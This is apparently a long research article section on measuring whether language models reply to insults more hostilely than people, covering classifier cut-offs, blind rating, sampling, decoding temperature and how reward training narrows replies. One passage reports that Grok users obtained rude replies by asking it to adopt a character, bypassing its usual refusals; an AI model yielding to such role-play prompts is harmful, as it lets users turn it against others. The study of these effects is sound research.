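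Whether a reply counts as toxic depends on the cut-off score. In *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (2024), a cut-off of 0.3 gave nearly perfect agreement with three human annotators, while the study of election tweets used 0.6. A reply that scores 0.4 would count as toxic under the first cut-off but not the second. Reporting the share of replies above every cut-off, for both people and the model, avoids having to choose one.

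### Using human raters who don't know the source

Human raters can correct a classifier without reading everything. The researcher draws a random sample of replies from each source, has people rate them, and estimates how much the classifier overcounts. In the example with the false excess of 9 points, the researcher would find an overcount of about 2.5 points for people and 11.5 for the model. Subtracting these from the classifier's rates gives 10% for both. The method works on average however poor the classifier is, but a worse classifier requires a larger sample.

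The correction has to be made separately for each source. When Yue and Vance applied a standard correction based on Haiku's overall error rates, the false rise grew from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level. With a more elaborate version of the sampling method, a thousand human labels were enough to rule out the rise.

Human ratings are essential if nobody has checked the classifier on text from the model in question, or if the replies rely on sarcasm. The raters should see the earlier turns. For about 9,900 of the replies in the news comments, raters who saw each reply alone called 7.2% toxic, while a separate group who also saw the comment it answered called 1.2% toxic.

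Raters should not know which replies are the model's, because someone who expects a model to be nasty may read an ambiguous joke as an attack. *CausalDetox* (2026) includes instructions for a blind test of ways to make models less toxic. Raters see the texts in random order, without being told which model wrote each one, and are asked not to guess.

Raters may recognise a model's insults even when the names are hidden. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, found that models wrote toxic text with a small, repetitive vocabulary of insults. A rater who keeps seeing the same phrases may work out that a model wrote them. To check for this, the researcher can ask the raters at the end to guess the source of each reply. If they do much better than chance, the ratings weren't really blind.

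Raters differ in what they find offensive. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports that people's identities and beliefs can affect their toxicity ratings, and that Perspective's scores match some people's views better than others'. The study should therefore use several raters with different backgrounds, and each should judge replies from both the model and people, so that differences between raters aren't mistaken for differences between the two sources.

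### Drawing enough replies

Imagine that people and model alike have a 2% chance of giving a hostile reply. The chance that 50 independent replies from the model include at least one hostile one is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

If a model and people both give hostile replies 2% of the time, a researcher who asks the model the same question 50 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one hostile reply. Comparing that reply with a single human reply, which has a 98% chance of being harmless, doesn't show that the model is more hostile, because 50 human replies would be just as likely to include a hostile one.

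Some standard measures of toxicity depend on how many texts are sampled. "Expected maximum toxicity" is the average score of the most toxic text in each batch, so it rises with batch size. When Gehman and colleagues had GPT-2 write without a prompt, the expected maximum was 0.44 for batches of 25 texts and 0.65 for batches of 100. They also report how often a batch of 25 contained at least one toxic text. For GPT-2 with non-toxic prompts this was 48%, which would take only a 2.6% chance per text if every prompt carried the same risk. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the expected maximum. It is a reasonable measure of how badly a model can behave, but it can't show that the model is worse than people unless human replies are scored in batches of the same size.

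A small sample can't establish how often a model is hostile. One hostile reply in 50 is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 11%. With 20 in 1,000, it narrows to between 1.2% and 3.1%. Those thousand replies should answer many different provocations, because a thousand answers to one insult show only how the model responds to that insult. If the model gives nearly the same answer every time, each additional reply also adds little information.

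### Comparing whole distributions

A researcher can detect a narrower range or a heavier tail by comparing the full set of scores. One way is to rank each reply among other texts by the same person, as in the study of election tweets. If a reply came from the same distribution as a user's 30 past tweets and no scores tied, each of the 31 texts would be equally likely to be the most toxic, so the reply would rank first about 3.2% of the time (1 in 31).

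Each model wrote roughly 3,900 replies in that study, so about 126 would be more hostile than all 30 tweets if the replies and tweets had the same distribution. If 400 were, the distributions would clearly differ. But the fair benchmark for excess hostility is the users' real replies. If 6% of those were more hostile than all 30 tweets, the model's rate would have to be higher than 6% to show excess hostility.

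A reply should also rank below all 30 tweets about once in 31 times. If a model's replies rank highest too often and lowest too rarely, the model is more toxic in general. If they rank both highest and lowest too often, its range of toxicity is too wide, and if they hardly ever do either, its range is too narrow.

A narrow range causes a further problem when researchers standardise their results. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by their pooled standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores typically vary around their group's average. In this invented example, people and a model reply to a polite message and to an insult, and raters score the hostility of each reply from 0 to 1.

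| Who replied | Average after a polite message | Average after an insult | Standard deviation in each group | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Model | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 2.0 |

The model's averages match people's exactly, so the insult raises average hostility by 0.10 in both. But the model's replies vary only a quarter as much as people's, which makes its standardised effect four times as large. Someone who saw only the last column would wrongly conclude that the model reacts to insults far more strongly than people do.

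This happens in practice. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, Chiron, to reproduce the spread of human answers as well as the averages. They tested it by simulating 15 social science studies that they had kept out of its training. Across 25 effects, Chiron's *d* differed from the human value by 0.22 on average. For GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the average difference was between 1.25 and 3.90, which is large given that a *d* of 0.8 is conventionally considered a large effect. In one comparison, each of these three models gave answers with no variation, so *d* could not be calculated.

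Wrong averages can add to errors in *d*, so a narrow range may not explain all of this. But a narrow range also makes chance-sized differences look significant, and Ye and colleagues found that pattern too. Where the human studies had found no effect, Chiron correctly showed none in 14 cases, compared with two to five for the models they compared it with.

The distortion was milder in the Baltimore survey, where the variance (the square of the standard deviation) averaged 0.06 for the simulated answers and 0.10 for the real ones. If the differences between averages were equal, that would inflate *d* by about 29%. Bafna and colleagues ran the model at a temperature of 0.3, which itself narrows the range of answers. To avoid the problem, researchers can report the plain difference between the averages, and divide it by the *human* standard deviation if they need a standardised figure.

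Researchers also need to know how much human results vary by chance. Bafna and colleagues split their human respondents at random into two halves and measured how well one half predicted the other, which set a ceiling for the model. Researchers can do the same with replies to insults. If two random halves of the human replies often differ in average hostility by 0.03, a gap of 0.03 between the model and people is not evidence that the model is more hostile.

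### Signs of a false excess

Some patterns in the results suggest that the fault lies in the comparison and not in the model.

| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The main evidence is a shocking quotation | The researcher picked the worst of many replies |
| The gap shrinks when both sides answer the same messages | The model faced more provocation than the people did |
| The gap appears with one wording of the prompt or in one quarrel | The result depends on that prompt or quarrel |
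| The gap appears at only one cut-off | Many replies score close to that cut-off |
| The classifier finds a gap but blind raters don't | The classifier has more false alarms on the model's style |
| *d* is large but the averages are close | The model's replies vary too little |

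## Decoding that favours the likeliest reply, and how to test it

If a model still looks more hostile than people after a fair comparison, decoding is the easiest cause to check, because a researcher can change it without retraining the model. Even if the model's probabilities match the variety of human replies, a decoding rule that favours the most likely reply could make its output more hostile than people's.

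The arithmetic allows this. In the experiments so far, though, favouring likely words has mostly made models milder or changed little.

### Temperature, greedy decoding and truncation

Decoding at a temperature of *T* raises each word's probability *p* to the power 1/*T*, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new probability of a word = *p*^(1/*T*) ÷ (sum of *p*^(1/*T*) over all possible words)

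At a temperature of 1 nothing changes. At 0.5 the power is 2, so a word that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. At 0 the formula would divide by zero, so programs simply take the likeliest word, which is called greedy decoding. (Grover gives the formula in terms of the model's raw scores, which the program divides by *T*. The result is the same.)

Two other rules, known as truncation, remove unlikely words altogether. As *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, top-k sampling draws from a fixed number of words, the *k* most probable. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, draws from the smallest set of words whose combined probability passes a threshold *p*, usually 0.9 to 0.95, so it keeps many words when the model's probabilities are spread out and few when they are concentrated. The table applies each rule to the four words that might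 follow "So long and thanks for".

| Next word | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Greedy | Top-k, *k* = 2 | Nucleus, *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| the | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| your | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| that | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Programs often combine temperature with truncation, and the order in which they are applied affects which words remain. According to *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026), the usual software applies temperature first. At a temperature of 0.5, "all" and "the" have a combined probability above 0.9, so nucleus sampling drops "your" as well as "that". A researcher who lowers the temperature and leaves truncation on can therefore change which words are available as well as their relative probabilities.

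### When the likeliest reply is an insult

For simplicity, treat each whole reply as a single choice. Suppose that after some provocation the model gives 55% of its probability to one hostile reply and 45% to one calm one. At a temperature of 0.5 the shares become

0.55² ÷ (0.55² + 0.45²) ≈ 0.60

and 0.40, and at 0 the model is hostile every time. If people also split 55 to 45, the model now exceeds the human baseline by 45 points, although its probabilities were exactly right. Reversing the shares reverses the effect, as in the example of the thirty insults.

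So far the majority has to be hostile before decoding can produce an excess. That condition disappears if insults come in fewer wordings than calm replies do. As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose the model gives 20% of its probability to each of two stock insults. The other 60% goes to calm replies, spread over 60 wordings of 1% each. Most replies are calm, yet the single likeliest reply is an insult. At a temperature of 0.5, applied to whole replies, the hostile share is

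(2 × 0.2²) ÷ (2 × 0.2² + 60 × 0.01²) = 0.08 ÷ 0.086 ≈ 93%

Even a temperature of 0.8 would give 58%, enough to turn a calm majority into a hostile one.

Real insults tend to be formulaic. Tantucci and Culpeper, who ran the parking study, cite two examples in *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*. In face-to-face disputes linked to religious hate crime, 89.3% of the impolite utterances used stock formulae, and in YouTube comments about Barack Obama's election, the figure for openly conventional impoliteness was 93.5%. But a formula is a pattern with slots to fill, such as "you" plus an insulting noun, so thousands of different insults can share one. Calm replies also have formulae, such as "sorry" and "whatever". The illustration works only if insults are more repetitive than calm replies, and these percentages cover only the insults.

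ChatGPT's replies in the parking disputes fit this idea poorly. If decoding had pushed it towards stock insults, it should have used more of them than people did, but it swore less and relied more on sarcasm. Post-training may have made stock insults unlikely before decoding began.

### Why word-by-word temperature can have the opposite effect

The 93% depends on sharpening whole replies, but ordinary software applies the temperature to one word at a time. Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that the two are not equivalent, and call the belief that they are a common misconception.

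Suppose both stock insults begin with "You" and all 60 calm replies begin with "Look", so the first word determines whether the reply is hostile. When the program picks that word, it has only the total probability of each opening, 0.4 for "You" and 0.6 for "Look", and it squares those totals. Sharpening whole replies would instead square each reply's probability and then add up the squares for each opening.

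| Method at a temperature of 0.5 | Weight of "You" | Weight of "Look" | Hostile replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word by word | (0.2 + 0.2)² = 0.16 | (60 × 0.01)² = 0.36 | 31% |
| Whole replies | 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 | 60 × 0.01² = 0.006 | 93% |

The same model, at nominally the same temperature, is therefore either less hostile than its own 40% or far more hostile. Greedy decoding would start with "Look" and never produce an insult, even though the most likely complete reply is an insult.

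Word-by-word decoding can still favour the insults if the calm replies begin in different ways. If the calm replies have ten different openings of 6% each, "You" is the likeliest first word at 40%, and a temperature of 0.5 raises its probability to 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 10 × 0.06²), or 82%. The effect of temperature on hostility therefore depends on how the probability divides over the first few words, which can't be inferred from the hostile share alone.

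*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that whole-reply sharpening favours openings with more predictable continuations than word-by-word temperature does. The opening of a stock insult would be an example. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) proves that the two methods differ by a factor that depends on the possible continuations, and that they are the same at the last word.

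Karan and Du wanted whole-reply sharpening because it improved base models' answers to maths and coding problems. To get it, they had to regenerate parts of each answer repeatedly, keeping or rejecting each new version according to its probability. An older method, beam search, also looks for the likeliest whole text, but *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* reports that conversational systems have largely abandoned it. The pure form of the stock-insult mechanism is therefore unlikely to operate in an ordinary chatbot, but the weaker form, which operates through the first few words, remains possible.

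### Asking for the "most plausible" reply

Researchers can request the most likely reply in the prompt, whatever the temperature. The parking study's prompt was "Give me the most plausible response by Xn to Yn", with the speakers and turn numbers filled in. Suppose 70 of 100 people would have insulted back at that point. The correct answer is then an insult, so a model that gave one all 100 times would have made no mistake. Its answers would look extreme only when compared with the 100 people's replies.

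Temperature can't undo this, because the model bases its predictions on text that includes the prompt. If the model gives one reply a 99% probability after reading the prompt, sampling at a temperature of 1 will produce that reply about 99% of the time.

A researcher can make the comparison fair in two ways. She can ask the model for "one reply that this person might give", which requests a sample. Or she can keep the original wording and ask people the same question, so that she compares the model's guesses about the most plausible reply with people's guesses. The first way is simpler but may not be enough, because GPT-4o answered A every time even when Jang and colleagues told it to answer B three times in ten.

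The wording doesn't guarantee hostility either, since ChatGPT was still milder on average than the people in the parking disputes.

### What happens when researchers change the temperature

Tests across a wide range of decoding settings provide evidence against this explanation. In *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022) had two early base models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, complete sentences such as "The man worked as", generating 100 texts per prompt at each setting. They used a classifier to identify texts that portrayed the person negatively. As GPT-2's temperature increased, the share of such texts rose from 15.6% to 28.1% for women and from 26.6% to 32.9% for men. With top-k and nucleus sampling, more varied output was also more negative.

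The formula predicts this result when unpleasant replies are in the minority. The result can't show what happens in a quarrel, where the likeliest reply may be unpleasant. The classifier also measured how people were portrayed, not insults addressed to them.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) studies a situation closer to a conflict. In its simulated wargames, the average escalation score per nation was 6.37 at a temperature of 1, 3.96 at 0.5 and 3.33 at 0.01. The range of scores also narrowed, from about 1 to 12 at the highest temperature to about 1 to 5 at the lowest. There were only ten simulations at each setting, and the score measures how far a conflict escalates, not rudeness. Still, if sharpening made models belligerent, the scores should have risen as the temperature fell.

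Other studies found that temperature had hardly any effect. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) found that temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0 mostly changed the format and length of the answers and barely changed the models' emotion scores. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave 16 models the first 500 words of human texts to continue and found no systematic difference in style between temperatures of 0 and 1. Among the exceptions, GPT-3.5 Turbo, run in a mode that simply continues text, imitated human style very well at 1 but came second to last at 0.

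The effects may be small partly because post-training has already concentrated the probabilities, so lowering the temperature changes them little. Grover's arithmetic tests are consistent with this. A base model's accuracy fell from 5.8% with greedy decoding to 3.8% at a temperature of 1, while the accuracy of two tuned models barely changed. But the three models differed in more than tuning.

Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) give an example in *B-score* where the effects of the model and of decoding can be roughly separated. They asked GPT-4o for a random digit 1,000 times at each of several temperatures. It answered 7 every time at 0, about 70% of the time at its default of 0.7, and about 40% of the time at 1.5, where an unbiased choice would give 10%. By the temperature formula, 70% at the default corresponds to between 48% and 64% at a temperature of 1, depending on how the other digits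 divided the rest. So the default setting added between 6 and 22 percentage points, and most of the bias was already in the model's probabilities.

An average over many prompts can hide how decoding affects each one. Che, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Unmasked?*, had Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, write stories about people in 60 occupations. Greedy decoding raised the share of female main characters only from 78.6% to 81.7%. If every prompt had produced women 78.6% of the time, greedy decoding should have made nearly all the characters female. Perhaps most prompts each produced one gender almost every time even at a temperature of 1, or some prompts moved towards women and others towards men, and the changes mostly cancelled out.

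Che and colleagues did find strong exaggeration in a different kind of model. Diffusion language models start from a text made of blanks and fill it in over several steps, not always from left to right. One of them, LLaDA, by default draws a word for every blank and keeps only the most probable ones, so an unusual word is likely to be discarded after it is drawn. This rule favours majorities even at a temperature of 1. When the researchers changed the rule to ignore which word had been drawn, exaggeration fell roughly in proportion to 1/*T* as the temperature rose, much as the formula implies. Under the default rule, exaggeration stayed high at every temperature they tried, from 0.3 to 1.3. Anyone who tests a diffusion model for hostility needs to report this rule as well as the temperature.

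The excess in the basketball-jersey dispute is hard to attribute to temperature, because Kwon and colleagues ran all four models at a temperature of 1. Unless hidden truncation was responsible, the cause lay elsewhere.

None of these sweeps compared the hostility of models and people in the same quarrels, which is what a direct test requires.

### Running the test

The researcher starts with a set of real quarrels, each cut off just after a provocation that a person went on to answer. She has to keep these transcripts fixed. If the model continues a quarrel from its own earlier replies, a small change in its first reply will change every later provocation, and she can no longer separate the effect of temperature from the effect of the conversation.

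She then collects replies at temperatures of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Collecting 50 replies to each of a hundred quarrels would give 5,000 replies per temperature, though at 0 the replies to each quarrel should be nearly identical. Going far above 1 adds little because the text becomes incoherent. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), a model choosing between products began to write nonsense above 1.8.

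Truncation has to be off throughout, but open-weight models often come with a settings file that turns it on. To keep it off, *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) disabled those files, left top-k out and set the nucleus threshold to 1, which keeps every word. It also reran one model at its default settings to check that sending the settings explicitly hadn't changed the results.

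Researchers should report the hostile share separately for each quarrel. For example, at a temperature of 1, a model might be hostile 70% of the time in 50 quarrels and 30% of the time in another 50. If greedy decoding makes it always hostile in the first group and never hostile in the second, the average is 50% at both settings, even though the model's behaviour has changed in every quarrel. Researchers should use half of the replies at temperature 1 to sort the quarrels into groups, and the other half as the baseline for measuring change. Otherwise, quarrels that looked unusually hostile by chance will appear to become less hostile.

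The measure matters as much as the grouping. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) reports the expected maximum toxicity of 25 texts per prompt at a temperature of 1. At low temperatures the 25 texts are more alike, so the most toxic one will usually score lower even if the average is unchanged. A temperature sweep should report the average and the share of hostile replies.

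The choice of classifier can also affect measured bias more than the temperature does. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2022) compared the toxicity of generated texts about women and men. Short GPT-2 texts about men were more toxic than those about women at a temperature of 0.6, but less toxic at 1. With GPT-3, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 reduced the ratio of toxicity in texts about women to that in texts about men from 1.83 to 1.60 on one classifier, but the ratio was about 0.85 at both temperatures on another classifier, Perspective. The paper also reported unusually large ratios under greedy decoding, which produced only one text per prompt.

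Finally, the researcher repeats the whole sweep with two prompts, the first asking for the "most plausible" reply and the second for "one possible" reply. Each pattern of results supports a different conclusion.

| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The model exceeds the human baseline at low temperatures but matches it at 1 | Decoding causes the excess |
| The excess is as large at 1 as at 0 | Something other than temperature causes it |
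| Hostility falls as the temperature falls | Decoding hides some of the model's hostility |
| The excess at 1 disappears with the "one possible" prompt | The original prompt was asking for the mode |

Decoding may explain only part of the excess. If the model exceeds people by 20 points at its usual temperature and by 15 at a temperature of 1, decoding accounts for 5 of the 20 points. The result in the second row is the clearest evidence against the decoding explanation, particularly if the excess appears with both prompts.

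A researcher can also test the stock-insult idea directly by counting how often replies repeat. In the illustration, two replies drawn at a temperature of 1 have an 8% chance of being the same insult (2 × 0.2²) and a 0.6% chance of being the same calm reply (60 × 0.01²). The 93% was calculated from these same two figures. A hundred replies make 4,950 pairs, so she would expect about 396 matching pairs of insults and 30 of calm replies. If calm replies repeat as often as insults, relative to their share, then insults are no more formulaic and the mechanism cannot operate. The count works best for short replies, because long ones rarely match word for word. The same count on human replies would show whether people's insults are more repetitive than their calm answers.

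For the first word, she may not need to sample, because she can read the probabilities directly from some models. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* compared sampling with reading the probabilities in a simulated choice between brands of nappies. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities and 1,000 sampled choices gave nearly the same average, and the probabilities varied much less between runs. In a quarrel, the probabilities would show whether "You" is the most likely first word, and so whether a lower temperature should make it more or less common.

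### What closed models hide

Companies that sell access to a model decide which settings a user can change. Like GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model in *Expressing Social Emotions* could be run only at its default temperature. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, one of Google's Gemini models kept its default top-k even when the researchers had turned off nucleus sampling, so truncation applied throughout that sweep.

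Default temperatures also differ between models. Vo and colleagues list 0.3 for Cohere's Command R models, 0.6 for Llama 3.1, 0.7 for GPT-4o and 1 for Gemini 1.5. If a researcher ranks models by hostility at their defaults, the ranking partly reflects these differences in temperature.

Models that reason before they reply add a further complication, because decoding also picks the words of the reasoning, which the reply depends on. Users can't always switch the reasoning off. Another Gemini model in the same study still wrote about 260 tokens of reasoning per answer at its lowest setting.

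With a closed model, a researcher can still compare the two prompts and draw many replies at the default setting. But if the replies are too hostile, she can't tell whether the company's decoding settings caused the hostility. She can run the full sweep on an open-weight model, but the result may not apply to the closed model, which may assign quite different probabilities to the first few words.

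## Fine-tuning that narrows the range of replies, and how to test it

If a model is still more hostile than people at a temperature of 1, with no words excluded from sampling, the extra hostility is in the model's probabilities and may come from post-training. Researchers have often found that a tuned model gives much the same answer every time where its base model gave many different ones, a pattern they call mode collapse. A model that collapsed onto an insult would insult everybody, including people most humans would have answered calmly.

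However, developers also use post-training to make models polite. In most quarrels, both the politeness and the narrowing make a calm reply more likely, so narrowing can cause excess hostility only under particular conditions.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It has two versions, which differ in whose replies they average over. If people give a reply *y* with probability *p*(*y*) and a model gives it with probability *q*(*y*), then

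forward KL = sum over all replies of *p*(*y*) × ln(*p*(*y*) ÷ *q*(*y*))

reverse KL = sum over all replies of *q*(*y*) × ln(*q*(*y*) ÷ *p*(*y*))

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the two distributions match. Forward KL averages over people's replies, so it is large when the model assigns almost no probability to a reply that people often give. Reverse KL averages over the model's replies, so a reply that the model never produces adds nothing to the sum.

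In the example where thirty of a hundred people insult back, a model that insults 1% of the time has a forward KL of 0.78 and a reverse KL of 0.31. If the model never insulted, the forward KL would be infinite, but the reverse KL would rise only to 0.36.

The log loss used to train base models equals the forward KL plus a constant (0.61 in this example), so reducing one reduces the other. That is why a base model spreads its probability over everything people wrote, including abuse. In reward training, the model writes replies, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, usually the model before this stage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, shows that this procedure minimises a reverse KL and calls the result "mode seeking", because the model can concentrate on one likely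 reply and ignore others.

This contrast is only part of the explanation, according to GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Reward training moves the model towards a target distribution. They argue that this target is usually narrow, so even a model that matched it perfectly would usually give a narrow range of replies.

### The optimal policy

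The target follows from a short derivation. Write π(*y*) for the probability that the model gives reply *y* (its "policy"), π_ref(*y*) for the reference model's probability, *r*(*y*) for the reward and β for the strength of the penalty. Training tries to maximise the average reward minus β times the reverse KL from the reference model:

sum of π(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β × sum of π(*y*) ln(π(*y*) ÷ π_ref(*y*))

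Now define a new distribution

π\*(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*) ÷ β) ÷ *Z*

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting it turns the quantity to be maximised into

β ln *Z* − β × KL(π‖π\*)

where KL(π‖π\*) is the reverse KL of the model from the new distribution. The first term doesn't depend on the model, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum comes when π equals π\*. For any two replies *a* and *b*, *Z* cancels out:

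π\*(*a*) ÷ π\*(*b*) = (π_ref(*a*) ÷ π_ref(*b*)) × exp((*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)) ÷ β)

Two replies with the same reward keep the relative odds they had in the reference model, but a small β exponentially magnifies even a slight difference in reward.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what this does when raters disagree. Developers usually estimate rewards from pairs of replies, using a formula in which a share *p* of raters preferring *a* to *b* corresponds to a reward gap of ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). The odds of *a* are therefore multiplied by (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) to the power 1/β. With equal starting odds, a 60% preference and β = 0.1, the new odds are

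(0.6 ÷ 0.4)¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1

so the preferred reply gets about 98% of the probability. Forty raters in a hundred liked the other reply better, and it has almost disappeared. With an 80% preference, Slocum and colleagues calculate that the favourite reaches 99.9999%. They put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so their example uses the mild end of the range. Real training may stop before it reaches the optimum, which would leave more variety than the formula predicts.

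### How familiar replies get ahead

Raters also tend to prefer familiar wording, a tendency that Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call typicality bias. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompts, where raters had scored both answers as equally correct. The raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model gave it a higher probability. The paper writes the reward as

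*r*(*y*) = true quality + α ln π_ref(*y*)

and estimates α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. In the optimal policy, the extra term raises the reference probability to the power 1 + α/β. Among equally good replies, this sharpens whole replies, which lowering the temperature in ordinary software doesn't do. Reward training could therefore favour a stock insult even though word-by-word decoding would not.

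The size of the effect is uncertain. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the power is 6.7, which would turn a 55–45 split into 79–21. But Zhang and colleagues measured typicality per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole reply. If raters respond to the average per token, the power for a ten-token reply is only 1.57, and the split becomes 58–42. Even this smaller power could matter where insults come in fewer wordings than calm replies. In the earlier illustration, where two stock insults had a probability of 20% each and sixty calm replies had 1% each, it would raise the hostile share from 40% to 79%.

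Likely replies have a further advantage because a reply can earn a reward only if the model writes it during training. In 16 attempts, a reply with a 1% probability has an 85% chance of never appearing, compared with 3% for a reply with a 20% probability. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that, of two correct answers, the one that was initially more likely is at least as likely as the other to gain probability.

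Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, go further and argue that the probabilities of two replies with the same reward will drift apart, because each update is proportional to the reply's current probability. Their argument concerns the path that training takes when it simply maximises reward, while the formula, which leaves the relative odds of equally rewarded replies unchanged, gives the end point under a penalty. The drift also requires some other reply with a lower reward, since a reply gains only when its reward is above average.

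### Why a narrower model is usually a calmer one

These mechanisms amplify whatever raters reward and whatever was already likely, hostile or not. Raters who compare answers to an insult will mostly prefer the calm one. Suppose that only 60% of them do, and that β is 0.1. If the base model insulted back 70% of the time, the optimal policy does so 4% of the time. The insult would remain the more likely reply only if the base model gave it more than 98% of the time.

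The table shows the two effects separately, using invented numbers for their strengths. Sharpening squares the odds of a hostile reply, and training for politeness divides them by ten.

| Base model's hostile share | After sharpening alone | After politeness training alone | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 9% | 9% |
| 80% | 94% | 29% | 62% |
| 95% | 99.7% | 66% | 97% |

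With both effects combined, the model becomes more hostile than its base version only in the last case, where nearly every reply was already hostile. So narrowing can explain excess hostility only in quarrels where the base model is already much more likely to give a hostile reply than any other kind, or where something in post-training rewards hostility.

Measurements of toxicity are consistent with this. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, base versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral often answered offensive prompts offensively, with toxicity probabilities that sometimes passed 98%. The instruction-tuned versions had probabilities more than 30% lower in some cases, but never zero. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of how well models predict the spread of human answers. Even the best models tested did very badly on questionnaires about manipulativeness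 and conspiracy beliefs, often worse than if they had given every answer the same probability. Hu and colleagues relate this to other findings that safety training can suppress disreputable points of view.

### Could post-training reward staying in character?

Developers train assistants to follow instructions, and some instructions ask them to play a character. A rater who compares two replies "in the voice of an angry driver" may well choose the one that sounds angrier. Suppose the real driver insults people in 30% of his replies, and the base model matches that rate. If 60% of raters find the insult more convincing, then at β = 0.1 the optimal policy insults people in 96% of its replies. Each rater's choice was reasonable, but raters compared only two replies at a time. Comparing a hundred of the model's replies with a hundred of the driver's would have revealed the exaggeration.

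No published test establishes that developers' rewards work this way, but some behaviour of deployed models is consistent with the idea. *@GrokSet* (2026) is a collection of exchanges between users of X and Grok, the site's built-in assistant. Grok generally handled direct abuse well. An automatic screen flagged 366 of its replies, none of them as severely toxic, and most were obscene or casually rude. Grok rarely produced these replies unprompted. Users typically got them by asking it to adopt a character or style, and Grok followed that instruction rather than refusing as it usually would.

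The same idea could account for the Gemini models' excess in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, which appeared only when the prompt included a user's tweets. But base models also match the tone of a prompt without being trained on a reward, and according to *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, they can even amplify a toxic tone. A researcher could distinguish between the two explanations by giving the same tweets to a base model and its tuned version. If only the tuned version overshoots, post-training is responsible.

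### What happens to the variety of opinions

The best measurements of narrowing come from opinion surveys and general writing tasks. They show that the output of post-trained models often varies too little, but since they don't cover quarrels, they can't show that a model's usual reply in one would be hostile.

In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) asked models to answer World Values Survey questions in the role of real respondents from twelve countries, and collected 10,000 answers from each model. The main measure was relative spread, which is the standard deviation of a model's answers divided by the standard deviation of the human answers. A ratio of 1 means the spreads are equal.

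| Version of Llama 3.1 70B | Relative spread | Exact answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.22 | 50.3% |
| After training on examples | 0.59 | 51.2% |
| After preference training | 0.64 | 49.7% |
| After reward training | 0.60 | 50.6% |

The base model's answers varied more than people's, while those of every post-trained model in the study varied less. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest, with 0.87 times the human spread. These figures come from greedy decoding, so the spread reflects how differently a model answers for different respondents. Ziaei repeated the test at a temperature of 1 only for two models trained further on the survey itself. Their spread barely changed (from 0.50 to 0.51 and from 0.62 to 0.65), but sampling might change the base model's figure more.

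When asked on a scale of 1 to 10 whether a man is justified in beating his wife, one of the survey-trained models answered 1, "never justifiable", for all 1,544 respondents. The average answer in Kenya was 3.44. GPT-4o's answers to this survey question didn't vary either. If the same is true of quarrels, a narrower range of replies would make the model *less* hostile than people.

Ziaei also tried to restore variety by rewarding each answer according to how common it was among real respondents, but the spread fell from 0.70 to 0.21. Always giving the most common answer maximizes such a reward, so training on it doesn't reproduce the human frequencies.

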